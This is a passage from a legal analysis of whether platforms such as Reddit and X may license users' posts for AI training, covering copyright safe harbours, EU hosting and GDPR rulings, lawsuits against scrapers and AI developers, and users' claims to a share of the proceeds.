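2. It didn't know that the material infringed copyright, and wasn't aware of facts that would have made this obvious to a reasonable person (courts call this "red-flag" knowledge). If it learned of the infringement later, it removed the material promptly.
3. It received no financial benefit directly attributable to the infringing activity, if it had the right and ability to control that activity.
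4. It removed the material promptly after a valid notice from the copyright owner.

The Second Circuit read the knowledge and control conditions leniently in *Viacom Int'l, Inc. v. YouTube, Inc.* (2012). It held that, under the knowledge condition, a host loses protection only if it knows about specific infringing items, not merely that its site contains some. The statute doesn't require the host to search for them. The court also held that control means more than the ability to delete material, because section 512(c) requires hosts to delete infringing material and every host that complied would otherwise disqualify itself. Control could mean, for example, giving users detailed instructions on content and turning away those who ignore them.

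The platform that displays the roof photograph easily meets these conditions because Ana uploaded it, nobody at the platform knows who took it, and the platform has no special influence over what she posts. If the neighbour sends a notice, the platform must remove the picture. Four days was fast enough in the Second Circuit's *McGucken v. Shutterstock, Inc.* (2026). The neighbour gets the picture taken down but no money for the time it was up.

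### The videos YouTube licensed to Verizon

*Viacom* is also the closest precedent on selling user content. Viacom, the Premier League and other copyright owners sued YouTube over about 79,000 clips that appeared on the site between 2005 and 2008. The Second Circuit held that § 512(c) covered YouTube's use of software to convert videos into a standard format, play them and suggest related ones.

The court found a fourth practice harder to judge. In 2007, YouTube picked about 2,000 videos, converted them for mobile phones and licensed them to Verizon Wireless. The copyright owners argued that such a deal doesn't happen at a user's direction if the platform selects the videos by hand, and the court thought the argument had "some force". But none of those videos was among the clips in the lawsuit, so the court sent the case back for the trial judge to find out whether YouTube had licensed any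 of the disputed clips to other companies and, if so, whether § 512(c) covered that.

In *Viacom International Inc. v. YouTube, Inc.*, the trial judge, Stanton (2013), found that Verizon was the only company for which YouTube had chosen videos by hand, copied them off its system and delivered them. Under its licences with Apple, Sony, Panasonic, TiVo and AT&T, YouTube's software converted every video on the site for those companies' devices, where people watched them directly from YouTube. The copyright owners objected that YouTube had made these deals for its own profit, not at any user's request. Stanton thought it didn't matter who had initiated the deals, because they made users' videos easier to watch and involved no manual selection. He ruled for YouTube, and the parties settled in 2014, so no court decided whether § 512(c) covered the Verizon deal.

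| Deal | Did staff choose the items? | Did copies leave the platform's system? | Ruling on § 512(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube with Verizon | Yes | Yes | None |
| YouTube with Apple, AT&T and others | No | No, beyond playback | Protected |
| Whole archive licensed for AI training | No | Yes | None |
| AI search tool that fetches a post and links to it | No | Depends on whether the tool keeps a copy | None |

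As in the Apple deal, nobody picks out the neighbour's photograph when an archive is licensed for AI training. But the developer stores a copy on its own computers and uses it to train a model instead of showing it to anyone. Stanton's reasoning depended on giving people better access to what users had stored, which training doesn't do. An AI search tool that fetches a post and links to it is much closer to what he protected.

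Ana allowed the platform to sell her post but didn't ask it to, and the neighbour did neither. The platform's best reply is that Ana directed the sale when she accepted terms that let it sublicense her content. But if permission counted as direction, a platform could extend the safe harbour to any use it listed in its terms. A court might still side with the platform, since Stanton didn't require users to ask for a deal, but a buyer or seller of an archive would be unwise to count on it.

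A platform that loses the safe harbour for selling posts should still keep it for displaying them on its site. In *Viacom*, both courts asked whether YouTube had licensed the particular clips in the lawsuit. That question would have been pointless if YouTube had lost its protection for everything by making one unprotected deal.

### When the platform picks the posts

A platform can also lose the safe harbour by choosing what appears on its site. LiveJournal, a blogging platform, published twenty user-submitted photographs belonging to the agency Mavrix. Volunteer moderators led by a LiveJournal employee reviewed submissions before they appeared, according to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Mavrix Photographs v. LiveJournal* (Paez, 2017). The trial judge had applied the safe harbour. The Ninth Circuit reversed, holding that the ordinary law of agency determines whether moderators act for the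 platform. It found a genuine factual dispute on that point (Justia, *Mavrix Photographs, LLC v. LiveJournal, Inc*, 2017). LiveJournal could keep the safe harbour even if the moderators were its agents, provided they only screened for things like infringement and pornography.

The Second Circuit adopted a similar rule in *McGucken*. Elliot McGucken, the photographer who had sued Newsweek over an Instagram post, complained that three contributors had uploaded 337 of his pictures to Shutterstock. Shutterstock had licensed 165 of them to customers for a total of $2,131.60 and shared the money with the contributors. The court held that a company that licenses images can still be a "service provider", and rejected a trial judge's contrary view in *AFP v. Morel*. But it warned that a company could fail other conditions of § 512(c) by licensing images.

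The court then looked at how the pictures got onto the site. Under its rule, a host no longer stores material at a user's direction if it applies its own aesthetic, editorial or marketing judgement to each item. Shutterstock's reviewers spent 10 to 20 seconds on an image and accepted about 93%, which suggests a light check. But they could also accept a picture with focus problems if it was "a really unique shot", which sounds more like editorial judgement. The Second Circuit sent the question back to the trial court, where both sides asked for summary judgment in April 2026 (Moreno, 2026, *Shutterstock, Photographer Clash Over DMCA Safe Harbor*).

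Goldman (2026), in *Pre-Publication Content Moderation Can Disqualify Services from the DMCA 512(c) Safe Harbor*, accused the court of adding to the doctrinal chaos of its earlier rulings. He has a point, since a site that employs people to check uploads for quality can no longer be confident that the safe harbour protects it.

Reddit faces less risk from these cases than Shutterstock does, because most Reddit posts appear without anyone at the company reviewing them first. Highlighting posts afterwards is also fairly safe. Vimeo kept the safe harbour in January 2025 even though its employees had commented on and curated hundreds of videos containing copyrighted music, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Second Circuit Clarifies When Content Moderation Risks DMCA Safe Harbor*. A platform would take a bigger risk if its staff assembled a premium dataset for an AI developer, such as the best-written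 repair guides. The staff would be selecting posts by hand, as YouTube did for Verizon, and using the kind of judgement that troubled the court in *McGucken*.

*McGucken* doesn't settle whether § 512(c) covers a data licensing deal, because the court never separately asked whether licensing pictures to customers counts as storage. Shutterstock also has a better argument than Reddit would, because its contributors upload pictures to have them licensed, whereas Ana only wanted to warn people about a builder.

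The case does help platforms in one way, because the court held that § 512(c) required Shutterstock only to disable access on its own system. Shutterstock's partners had kept showing thumbnails of McGucken's pictures for months after his notice, and customers had gone on using their copies. The neighbour's notice therefore wouldn't oblige the platform to get the AI developer's copy removed. Reddit's policy that licensees must respect deletions goes further than copyright law does here.

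### Who pays for the photograph

If the safe harbour doesn't cover the sale, the neighbour still has to prove infringement. A copyright owner who registered a work in time can claim between $750 and $30,000 for it without proving any loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Few people register snapshots, so the neighbour could probably claim only actual losses and any profits the platform made from the picture, which might come to a few dollars. News agencies and professional photographers pose a greater risk to the platform because they are more likely to register their work and users often repost their pictures.

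Ana's warranty makes her responsible for the loss, but in practice the platform and the AI developer would bear it, in shares that depend on their contract. The developer has no licence for the photograph, and it can't use § 512(c) for its training copy because it made that copy for its own purposes. It would have to rely on fair use, or on a promise by the platform to cover its losses.

### The European exemption for neutral hosts

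European law doesn't separate defamation from copyright as sharply as American law does. Article 14 of the e-Commerce Directive of 2000 gave hosts a single exemption for most kinds of illegal user content. That exemption is now in Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, as Heuking's *CJEU denies hosting safe harbour for GDPR infringements* (2026) notes. To qualify, a host must not know about the illegal content and, if someone claims damages, must not be aware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it knows, it must act promptly. A platform that left Ana's post up after the builder had shown it to be false could therefore be liable in Europe, though Section 230 would still protect it in the United States.

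The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) also requires the host to be neutral. In *L'Oréal v. eBay* (2011), it held that a marketplace loses the exemption if it plays an active role that gives it knowledge of, or control over, sellers' offers, for example by helping to promote them. Setting terms and charging for the service don't count as an active role. In the copyright cases *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), the court held that having a search function and automatic recommendations doesn't show that a platform knows about particular illegal uploads.

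Article 17 of the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive has since removed the hosting exemption for copyright claims against many commercial services that give the public access to large numbers of user uploads. These services must make their best efforts to get licences and to keep out works that owners have identified.

A platform shouldn't lose its neutrality by licensing an archive in bulk, because exporting billions of items with software doesn't give it knowledge of Ana's post. But the hosting exemption covers information that a host stores for a user, so, like § 512(c), it is hard to apply to the developer's copy.

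### *Russmedia* and broad terms of service

*Russmedia*, which the CJEU decided on 2 December 2025, best supports the view that a platform loses its protection by taking a broad licence. In August 2018 an unidentified person placed an advertisement on publi24.ro, a Romanian marketplace that Russmedia owned. The advertisement falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it. According to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), one Romanian court awarded her €7,000, a second reversed the award on the ground that Russmedia was merely a host, and a third asked the CJEU for guidance.

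Russmedia's terms resembled Reddit's. According to the CJEU's *X mod Russmedia Digital SRL* (2025), the company claimed no ownership of advertisements but reserved the right to copy, distribute, alter and translate them, pass them to partners, and delete them without a valid reason. The Romanian court asked whether a host with such terms could use the exemption. The CJEU first considered whether Russmedia was a "controller" under the GDPR, meaning someone who decides, alone or with others, why and how to process personal data.

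The court held that Russmedia and the anonymous advertiser were joint controllers. The advertisement reached the public only through the marketplace, and Russmedia published it partly for its own commercial purposes. The court relied on terms that gave Russmedia "considerable freedom to exploit the information published" (quoted in Woods, 2025, *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*).

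As a controller, Russmedia had to identify advertisements containing sensitive data, such as details of someone's sex life, before it published them. It also had to check that the advertiser was the person concerned or had that person's explicit consent, and refuse the advertisement if neither was true and no other GDPR exception applied. It had to take measures to stop other websites from copying such advertisements.

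The hosting exemption did not excuse Russmedia from these duties, because it doesn't override data protection law. MediaLaws' *Online platforms liability and the processing of sensitive data* explains that a platform can have the exemption for illegal content and still owe duties under the GDPR. Verfassungsblog (2025) points out that Russmedia could therefore be liable even though it had removed the advertisement as the exemption required.

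Russmedia's terms helped make it a controller, but the hosting exemption wouldn't have protected any controller from these claims, whatever its terms said. It is unclear how much the terms mattered. The law firm Reed Smith suggests that platforms with narrower clauses might not be controllers, and an article on LexBlog warns against overstating the value of a precedent with such specific facts. The judgment supports the more limited conclusion that reserving broad rights in user content can expose a platform in Europe to data protection claims.

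A platform that sells posts is more exposed than one that only reserves the right to. It decides whether and why to sell them, so it would very likely be a controller for the sale even if its terms claimed only modest rights in the posts. The builder could then seek compensation under the GDPR because the platform had passed on inaccurate personal data about him. The checks that Russmedia should have made before publication probably wouldn't help him, because they are for sensitive data and the GDPR's list of sensitive data doesn't include accusations of fraud. Separate rules do restrict data about criminal offences. If he sued for defamation instead, the platform could still use the hosting exemption for the post on its site until it learned that the accusation was false.

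## Can a platform stop others from copying posts it does not own?

Suppose an AI developer uses a program to copy Ana's post about the builder from the platform without paying anyone. Ana can register her copyright and sue for infringement, though the developer may have a fair use defence. The platform can't sue for infringement because it holds only a non-exclusive licence.

Platforms have therefore tried other claims, based on their terms of service, their servers, unfair competition law and a federal ban on bypassing technical barriers. Claims about how a scraper reached the posts have generally done better than claims about the copying. But judges disagree about which claims are really about copying, and none of the main AI cases has reached trial.

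### Why the platform can't sue for infringement

Under the Copyright Act, only the owner of an exclusive right can sue someone for infringing it. The Ninth Circuit explained in *Minden Pictures v. John Wiley & Sons* (2015) that a non-exclusive licensee has rights against the person who granted the licence but "no legal right to exclude others". Similarly, if Ana lets a neighbour park on her drive, the neighbour can't have other people's cars towed away.

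A platform can't sue for copyright infringement of users' posts if users have given it only the right to sue. In *Silvers v. Sony Pictures* (2005), the Ninth Circuit held that a copyright owner can't transfer the right to sue separately from the exclusive rights it protects. An exclusive licence would let the platform sue, but the big platforms don't take one, possibly because they fear weakening their safe harbours.

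A platform owns what its employees write. It may also own a thin copyright in how it arranges posts, but a scraper that takes the text without the layout doesn't copy that arrangement.

### The other claims

Platforms have mainly relied on these claims against scrapers:

- **Breach of contract:** the scraper broke terms of service that forbid scraping.
- **Tortious interference with contract:** the scraper caused other people to break their contracts with the platform, or disrupted those contracts.
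- **Trespass to chattels:** the scraper interfered with the platform's movable property, meaning its servers.
- **Unjust enrichment:** the scraper kept a benefit that it would be unfair to keep.
- **Unfair competition:** in California, section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code forbids "unlawful, unfair, or fraudulent" business practices.
- **Circumvention:** the scraper got round a technical barrier that controls access to copyrighted works, which § 1201 of the DMCA forbids.

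A platform can sue a scraper for breach of contract only if the scraper agreed to its terms, and scrapers usually read public pages without opening an account. For ordinary visitors, courts look for conspicuous notice of the terms and a clear sign of agreement. Commercial scrapers have a harder time avoiding the terms, because a company that knows them can accept them by continuing to use the site. The terms must also prohibit the scraping. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (January 2024), a federal judge in California ruled for the scraper because Meta's terms didn't forbid collecting public data while logged out.

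A trespass claim requires harm to the property. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former Intel employee sent thousands of critical emails to the company's staff. The California Supreme Court ruled for him because the messages hadn't damaged Intel's computers or slowed them down, and annoyance and wasted staff time weren't enough to support the claim.

Platforms have also tried to stop scraping with federal anti-hacking law. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that this law probably doesn't forbid scraping pages open to everyone, though hiQ later lost on LinkedIn's contract claim.

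### Two tests for copyright preemption

A platform can prove every part of a state-law claim and still lose, because federal copyright law overrides state claims that duplicate or interfere with it. Courts use two tests to decide whether copyright law overrides a claim.

Section 301 of the Copyright Act expressly preempts a state claim if the material is of a kind that copyright covers and the state right is equivalent to one of a copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as the right to copy. Posts easily meet the first condition. Even material too short or too factual for copyright protection can meet it, because states could otherwise give private owners control of what Congress left free for everyone.

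The second condition usually depends on whether the plaintiff must prove an "extra element" beyond copying, distribution or display that changes the nature of the claim. A claim that someone published a manuscript after promising to keep it secret has an extra element, the breach of confidence, but a claim that someone copied the manuscript and made money from it does not.

Courts disagree about whether a simple promise not to copy is an extra element. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced a licence against a man who had bought a telephone directory on CD-ROM and put its listings online in breach of the licence. It reasoned that a contract binds only the people who make it, while copyright binds everyone. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), Genius, a website that publishes song lyrics under licence, accused Google of showing transcriptions copied from its site in breach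 of its terms. The Second Circuit held that copyright preempted the contract claim because it was, in substance, a complaint about copying. Like Reddit, Genius had permission to display the text but didn't own it.

Under the conflict test, copyright law preempts a state claim if enforcing the claim would obstruct what Congress was trying to achieve. A claim with an extra element can still fail this test. It is less predictable than the extra-element test because judges have to decide what the purposes of copyright law are and how much interference is too much.

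### *X Corp. v. Bright Data*

X sued Bright Data in July 2023. Bright Data sold posts it had scraped from X, tools that let customers do their own scraping, and proxy services that route requests through other computers' internet addresses. X sold access to the same posts through its own API. In May 2024, Judge Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the whole complaint but allowed X to try again.

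Alsup separated the claims about access to X's computers from those about copying and selling posts. He thought the contract was valid and that Bright Data was bound by it, because the company had registered an X account in February 2016 and knew the terms. That held even if, as Bright Data said, it had since closed the account. But X hadn't shown that the access caused any harm. It had only asserted that scraping reduced the capacity of its servers, and its lawyer conceded at the hearing that X didn't know how much intrusion there had been.

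X lost on copying and selling because of the conflict test. Alsup gave three reasons:

1. **X would override its users' rights.** A photographer who posts a picture on X decides who else may copy it. X's terms would let X, a non-exclusive licensee, make that decision instead.
2. **X would eliminate fair use.** Under X's terms, everyone would need X's permission, even for copying that a court would consider fair.
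3. **X would control material that nobody owns.** X's ban on scraping also covers likes, user names and very short comments.

The judge thought the scale of X's terms made their conflict with copyright law worse. Two sophisticated companies could adjust their rights in a negotiated contract, but X was imposing standard terms on hundreds of millions of people. A platform should therefore still be able to enforce the limits in a data licensing deal against the developer that signed it.

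Alsup also did not rule out claims that protect users' privacy, which is not the purpose of copyright law. But X had described its injury as lost sales. In his view, X was willing to let others copy its users' posts "so long as it gets paid".

X filed a new, much more detailed complaint in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. It alleged that scrapers made up only 3% to 5% of its total traffic but 99% of requests to some parts of the site, and that they often requested content that few ordinary users view, which cost more to retrieve. X said it had to buy 10% to 20% more server capacity, at more than $100 million a year, and still suffered occasional failures. It also alleged that scraping on Bright Data's scale required fake accounts and millions of changing internet addresses to evade X's limits.

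On 26 November 2024, Alsup let X proceed with its access claims for trespass, breach of contract, interference with contracts, and unlawful and fraudulent business practices. He rejected the claim of "unfair" practices because California law requires a company making that claim against a competitor to show a threat to competition itself, and he suspected that X's control of the data posed the greater threat.

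Alsup again refused to allow the claims about copying and selling. X now acknowledged that users could license their posts to Bright Data themselves, but he thought this only confirmed that X was asserting a right it didn't have. He compared X to a historian who assembles other people's quotations and some facts into a manuscript. If a rival breaks in and takes only the quotations and facts, the historian may have a claim over the break-in but has no claim over the copying.

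X also argued that scrapers couldn't honour users' deletions and might sell to anyone. Alsup replied that these concerns were reasons to bring claims about privacy or misuse, and that X wasn't asking for any remedy that would address them.

In the November order, Alsup accepted the API fees that Bright Data's customers would have paid if they had been unable to scrape as one measure of X's loss on the interference claim. He warned that the evidence might not support this theory. If it did, X could recover through an access claim much of the money it couldn't seek through a copying claim.

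X's new claims under § 1201 and two computer-access laws also went forward, though Bright Data had not yet contested them. The case moved to discovery, in which the parties exchange evidence. No court appears to have published a final judgment on the surviving claims or an appeal ruling on Alsup's preemption theory.

### *Reddit v. Anthropic*

Reddit sued Anthropic, which develops the Claude chatbot, in a California state court in San Francisco on 4 June 2025. Reddit alleged that Anthropic had scraped the site for training data after being asked not to, and had trained on users' personal data without their consent. Anthropic said it disagreed and would defend itself "vigorously" (Fortune (2025)). Reddit brought five state-law claims: breach of contract, unjust enrichment, trespass to chattels, tortious interference and unfair competition.

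Reddit brought no copyright claim. Vivek Jayaram, an intellectual property lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court*, thought Reddit was avoiding copyright because such claims are harder to prove. A simpler explanation for nearly all the posts is that Reddit doesn't own them.

Anthropic moved the case to federal court in July 2025, arguing that the claims were really about copyright. Having a federal defence isn't usually enough to move a case, so Anthropic had to show that at least one claim was so close to copyright infringement that federal law had replaced it.

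Judge Trina Thompson sent the case back to the state court in an order entered on 30 March 2026. She agreed that Reddit's posts were the kind of material copyright covers, but found an extra element in every claim. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* sets out what she relied on:

- **Contract:** Reddit's user agreement restricts methods of access and forbids conduct that impairs its systems.
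- **Unjust enrichment and trespass:** Reddit alleged that Anthropic had bypassed technical safeguards.
- **Interference:** Reddit had promised its users to protect their privacy, and alleged that Anthropic had bypassed the measures that did so.
- **Unfair competition:** Reddit alleged, among other things, that Anthropic publicly claimed to obey robots.txt files while ignoring Reddit's.

Crowell & Moring (2026) warned that the decision might encourage others to sue AI developers in state courts, since developers trained many models on scraped data. The prediction is reasonable, but the order is a weaker precedent than it looks. Thompson wrote that the court "finds" Anthropic bound by the user agreement, but Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* that such statements rest on allegations Anthropic had not yet had to answer. Anthropic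 also had the burden of justifying the move to federal court, and the judge had to resolve any doubt against it.

Her ruling also concerned the express test. The conflict test, under which X lost, is an ordinary defence and isn't grounds for moving a case to federal court, so Anthropic could still raise it before the state judge.

One exchange at the March hearing may help Anthropic there, though it sounds like an admission that Anthropic broke the rules. According to Rijo, Anthropic's lawyer agreed with Thompson that the user agreement permits automated visits but not scraping. If the bots were allowed to visit and broke the agreement only by extracting posts, Reddit's contract claim looks more like a complaint about copying.

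In June 2026 Anthropic filed a demurrer, a request to dismiss claims that would fail even if the plaintiff's allegations were true. According to MLex's *Reddit's data-scraping lawsuit against Anthropic preempted by copyright law, Anthropic argues* (2026), Anthropic argued that Reddit wanted to enforce rights "equivalent to, but in conflict with" copyright, an argument that raised both preemption tests. Anthropic also argued that Reddit hadn't alleged enough facts to support its claims.

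Judge Harold Kahn heard nearly two hours of argument on 12 August, according to Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026). Reddit argued that Anthropic had scraped posts and had also violated Reddit's privacy policies and other rules on how companies could use the data. Miller (2026), in *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit*, reported that Kahn seemed receptive to the privacy argument but gave no sign of how he would rule. No outlet appears to have reported a decision by early December 2026.

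Kahn's ruling will matter more than the remand order because he must decide whether copyright law defeats the claims, while the remand order addressed only which court should hear them. If he follows Alsup's reasoning, much will depend on whether Reddit wants a remedy that protects users or payment for a licence.

### *Reddit v. SerpApi and Perplexity*

Reddit's second lawsuit, filed in a federal court in New York in October 2025, concerned posts copied from Google rather than from Reddit itself. Google shows snippets of Reddit threads in its search results, and SerpApi sells a tool that collects those results automatically. According to Reddit, the AI search company Perplexity used the tool to gather snippets and based its answers on them. Reddit (2025) alleged in its complaint that Perplexity's citations to Reddit increased forty-fold after Reddit told it to stop.

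Because the defendants took the posts from Google's pages, Reddit had no obvious claim over access to its own servers and relied mainly on § 1201. Google uses SearchGuard to keep automated programs out of its results, partly with CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for software. Reddit alleged that SerpApi's tool defeated SearchGuard by imitating human visitors.

Section 1201(a)(1) forbids bypassing a measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, and subsection (a)(2) forbids supplying tools for doing so. Subsection (b) forbids supplying tools that defeat measures limiting what people can do with a work once they have it, such as software that prevents copying a film. A successful plaintiff can choose damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, so the total can grow quickly when software makes millions of requests.

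Only copyright owners can sue for infringement, but § 1201 lets "any person injured" sue. The defendants in *Reddit v. SerpApi* argued that only copyright owners could bring § 1201 claims, but on 31 July 2026 the court disagreed and let most of the § 1201 claims proceed. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* describes the ruling in detail.

Reddit's staff have written tens of thousands of posts and comments, which helped the company show an injury because harm to its copyrights in them resembles ordinary infringement. The court also accepted that Reddit might have suffered two other harms. Scraping could damage its reputation with users by defeating its deletion feature, which encourages people to talk openly about subjects such as addiction and fertility. Reddit could also have lost profits, because SerpApi's tool removed Perplexity's reason to buy a licence like those other AI companies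 had bought.

SerpApi argued that search snippets were too short for copyright protection. The court replied that the rule against protecting short phrases covers names, titles and slogans of a few words, and that at least some of the snippets were several sentences long.

The defendants also argued that SearchGuard doesn't control access to posts that any person can read on Google. The court compared SearchGuard to a face-recognition lock that admits a home's residents and keeps out everyone else. That comparison slightly favors Reddit, because Google's search pages are open to the whole public and closed to bots. Still, the text of § 1201 doesn't exempt a barrier just because it lets some visitors through.

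The user agreement mattered because § 1201 protects only measures that operate with the copyright owner's authority, and for most posts the owner is the user. Reddit relied on a chain of permissions in which users granted it broad rights in their posts, and its contract with Google restricted Google's use of those posts and required protection against unauthorised access. The court held that copyright owners need not approve a particular barrier as long as they broadly authorised measures to control access. So although Ana's non-exclusive licence gives the platform no right to sue for infringement, it may help the platform sue someone who gets past a barrier around her post.

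Google had brought its own § 1201 lawsuit against SerpApi in California, but in *Google v. SerpApi* (2026) the court dismissed the claims at the same stage because Google hadn't alleged enough about the terms of its licences. Reddit, by contrast, described specific restrictions in its agreement with Google. Google might be able to fix its claims for content it licenses, but most websites in its results have no such agreement with it. A platform that gets the same permission from every user has an easier case.

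The New York court dismissed Reddit's claim under § 1201(b) because SearchGuard keeps programs out but doesn't limit what they can do with posts they obtain. It also held that the Copyright Act preempted the unjust enrichment and unfair competition claims because both were essentially about copying, and bypassing SearchGuard didn't change that. The civil conspiracy claim survived because it rested on the alleged agreement to violate § 1201.

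Thompson treated the bypassing of safeguards as an extra element in Reddit's unjust enrichment claim against Anthropic, while the New York court held in its preemption ruling that it wasn't one. Some of the conflict arises because the cases were at different stages, and Thompson had to resolve doubts in Reddit's favour. But the two judges also seem to disagree about what the claim is for. The New York view is more convincing, since unjust enrichment concerns the benefit a defendant kept, and here the benefit was the text of the posts.

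Creators can also use § 1201 when someone circumvents protections that a platform built, without waiting for the platform to sue. A federal judge in California refused to dismiss a lawsuit in which YouTube creators accuse TikTok's owner, ByteDance, of scraping millions of videos to train AI products. The judge found it plausible that ByteDance had circumvented at least some of YouTube's protections, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*.

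### How the rulings compare

In the table, "allowed" means only that a claim survived an early attempt to dismiss it. A dash means the ruling didn't address that type of claim.

| Claim | *X v. Bright Data*, California federal court, November 2024 | *Reddit v. Anthropic*, California federal court, March 2026 | *Reddit v. SerpApi*, New York federal court, July 2026 | *Google v. SerpApi*, California federal court, 2026 |
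|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Allowed for access, preempted for copying | Not preempted | — | — |
| Interference with contracts | Allowed for access, preempted for copying | Not preempted | — | — |
| Trespass to servers | Allowed | Not preempted | — | — |
| Unjust enrichment | Preempted | Not preempted | Preempted | — |
| Unfair competition | Allowed for unlawful and fraudulent practices, rejected for unfair ones | Not preempted | Preempted | — |
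| § 1201(a), bypassing access controls | Allowed, not yet contested | — | Allowed | Dismissed |
| § 1201(b), defeating limits on use | — | — | Dismissed | — |

All four rulings came from trial courts, so none of them binds other judges.

### Should platforms be able to exclude scrapers?

Platforms say that control over scraping protects their users. If Ana deletes a post about her health, Reddit can enforce the deletion against its licensees but not against a scraper it may not know about. The argument has force because Ana can't monitor hundreds of scrapers, and only the platform has both the technical records and the money to sue.

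Concern for users who delete their posts supports an order that a developer remove deleted posts and stop collecting them, but it doesn't justify paying the platform a licence fee for the billions of posts that nobody has deleted. Reddit has a better case than X did, because it has made privacy central to its claims. But Reddit also sells the posts, and a company that paid would be free to train on them.

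Platforms also point to their investment. Reddit has paid for servers, software and staff for two decades, and developers have less reason to buy a licence if they can copy the posts for nothing. If X's figure of $100 million a year for extra servers is accurate, that cost is a good reason to make scrapers pay for the load they cause. It's a weaker reason to give platforms control of the posts, because under *Feist* effort alone doesn't create a copyright, and users and volunteer moderators did much of the work on Reddit. Without that control, Reddit could still sell its labelled, constantly updated feed.

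Critics see the lawsuits as an attempt to charge for public speech that platforms don't own. Techdirt's *Reddit’s ‘AI Scraping’ Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025) describes the SerpApi case as an attack on the open internet rather than the usual attempt by companies to wall off the web and charge for access. Google can afford to pay for access, but an academic studying housing complaints or a new search company may not. Ana might also want her warning about the builder to spread as widely as possible, in which case the platform's ban on copying works against her.

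This concern applies especially to § 1201. Copyright preemption limits only state law, so it doesn't stop a platform from using a federal statute to do what Alsup wouldn't let X do by contract. Courts are divided on whether a § 1201 plaintiff must show that the circumvention was connected to copyright infringement. The New York court avoided the question by finding that Reddit had alleged such a connection. If no connection is necessary, a developer could be liable for getting past a CAPTCHA even when its copying was fair use, and the platform would have the control over fair use that Alsup objected to.

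Platforms can also put up barriers without suing anyone. Alsup stressed that he wasn't telling X to stop using CAPTCHAs or limiting how many posts each visitor can see. Requiring a login would also strengthen a platform's legal position, because every reader would have to accept the terms and a scraper would need an account, perhaps a fake one. The National Law Review advises platforms to monitor API use and document the burden on their servers, which would help them prove the harm that X initially couldn't. Reddit's planned test of showing posts only to logged-in users fits this strategy. With that restriction, someone looking for a reliable builder would need an account to read Ana's warning.

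## Can users claim part of the money under current law?

Ana complains that the platform sold her writing and kept all the money. She could try several claims for a share, but for a public post under ordinary terms of service, all of them would probably fail. People have won money from technology companies that used their data, writing or faces, but mostly when the company did something they had not agreed to.

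No court appears to have awarded users a share of a data licensing deal, and Reddit's users don't seem to have sued for one. The Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse (2025) lists a proposed class action against Reddit from June 2025, but the plaintiffs are investors who accuse the company of misleading them about its traffic from Google Search.

### Breach of contract

Ana would have to show that the platform made her a promise, broke it and caused her a loss. No major platform promises to pay for AI training. Reddit's licence is royalty-free, and under X's terms, access to X is sufficient payment. Courts sometimes add unwritten terms to a contract, such as a duty to act in good faith, but not to contradict the written price.

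She would do no better by objecting that the platform had changed its terms. A user who sued Instagram over new terms lost because the company had given notice and users could leave. *Court Blesses Instagram's Right to Unilaterally Amend Its User Agreement*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, noted that the result might differ for people who had already left if Instagram then used their photographs in ways they hadn't expected.

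A user has a better case if the platform broke a specific promise about privacy. According to The Record's *LinkedIn sued for allegedly training AI models with private messages without consent*, LinkedIn's paying customers sued in a California federal court in January 2025, alleging that the company had let others train AI on their private messages. They said LinkedIn had turned on a data-sharing setting by default before telling anyone. The plaintiff who brought the case dropped it within days, after LinkedIn showed his lawyers that it hadn't used private messages for training.

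Even a successful contract claim wouldn't normally give a user part of the sale price, because contract damages usually cover the user's loss and not the company's gain. Reddit's terms also exclude lost profits.

### Unjust enrichment and the Huffington Post bloggers

Unjust enrichment doesn't require a promise. In New York, the plaintiff must show that the defendant benefited at her expense and that "equity and good conscience" require it to pay her back. But courts usually reject the claim if a valid contract already covers the subject, because allowing it would let a judge change a price the parties had agreed on. Copyright law may also preempt Ana's claim, as it did Reddit's unjust enrichment claim against SerpApi.

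The closest precedent is *Tasini v. AOL*. The Huffington Post, a news site founded in 2005, published bloggers alongside paid staff and articles from other sites, and offered the bloggers exposure instead of money. AOL bought the site for $315 million in 2011. Courthouse News reported that the lead plaintiff, Jonathan Tasini, had written 216 articles without pay and that the site had been drawing 26 million visitors a month. Tasini had earlier led the freelance writers who won a 2001 Supreme Court ruling against the New York Times over the resale of their articles to electronic databases.

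Tasini and four other writers sued on behalf of all the unpaid bloggers and asked for a third of the purchase price, at least $105 million. They argued that the site had been unjustly enriched by their work and had deceived them in breach of New York's consumer protection law.

Judge John Koeltl dismissed the case, *Tasini v. AOL, Inc.*, in March 2012. He accepted that the bloggers' work had value, but they had known from the start that the site wouldn't pay them. He wrote that nobody had forced them to contribute and that they had entered the arrangement "with eyes wide open" (quoted in The Unruly of Law, 2012). Balasubramani (2012), in *Lawsuit From Huffington Post Unpaid Contributors Gets the Boot*, called the lawsuit ill-conceived.

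On appeal, the bloggers argued that the site had duped them into writing for free. The Second Circuit rejected this argument in December 2012, according to Mass Law Blog's *You Want to Blog for Huffpost?* (2012). The bloggers' complaint did not allege that the site had described their work as purely a public service or promised not to sell the business.

Ana's position is weaker than the bloggers' in one respect, because she accepted a written "royalty-free" licence. She could reply that the bloggers knew they were writing for a commercial news site, while she had no idea that a developer would train a chatbot on her post. But the bloggers hadn't foreseen the sale to AOL either, and Koeltl asked whether they had expected to be paid, not whether they had predicted how the site would make money. The appeal ruling was an unpublished order that isn't binding, and New York decisions don't control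 California courts, so the question is still open in California.

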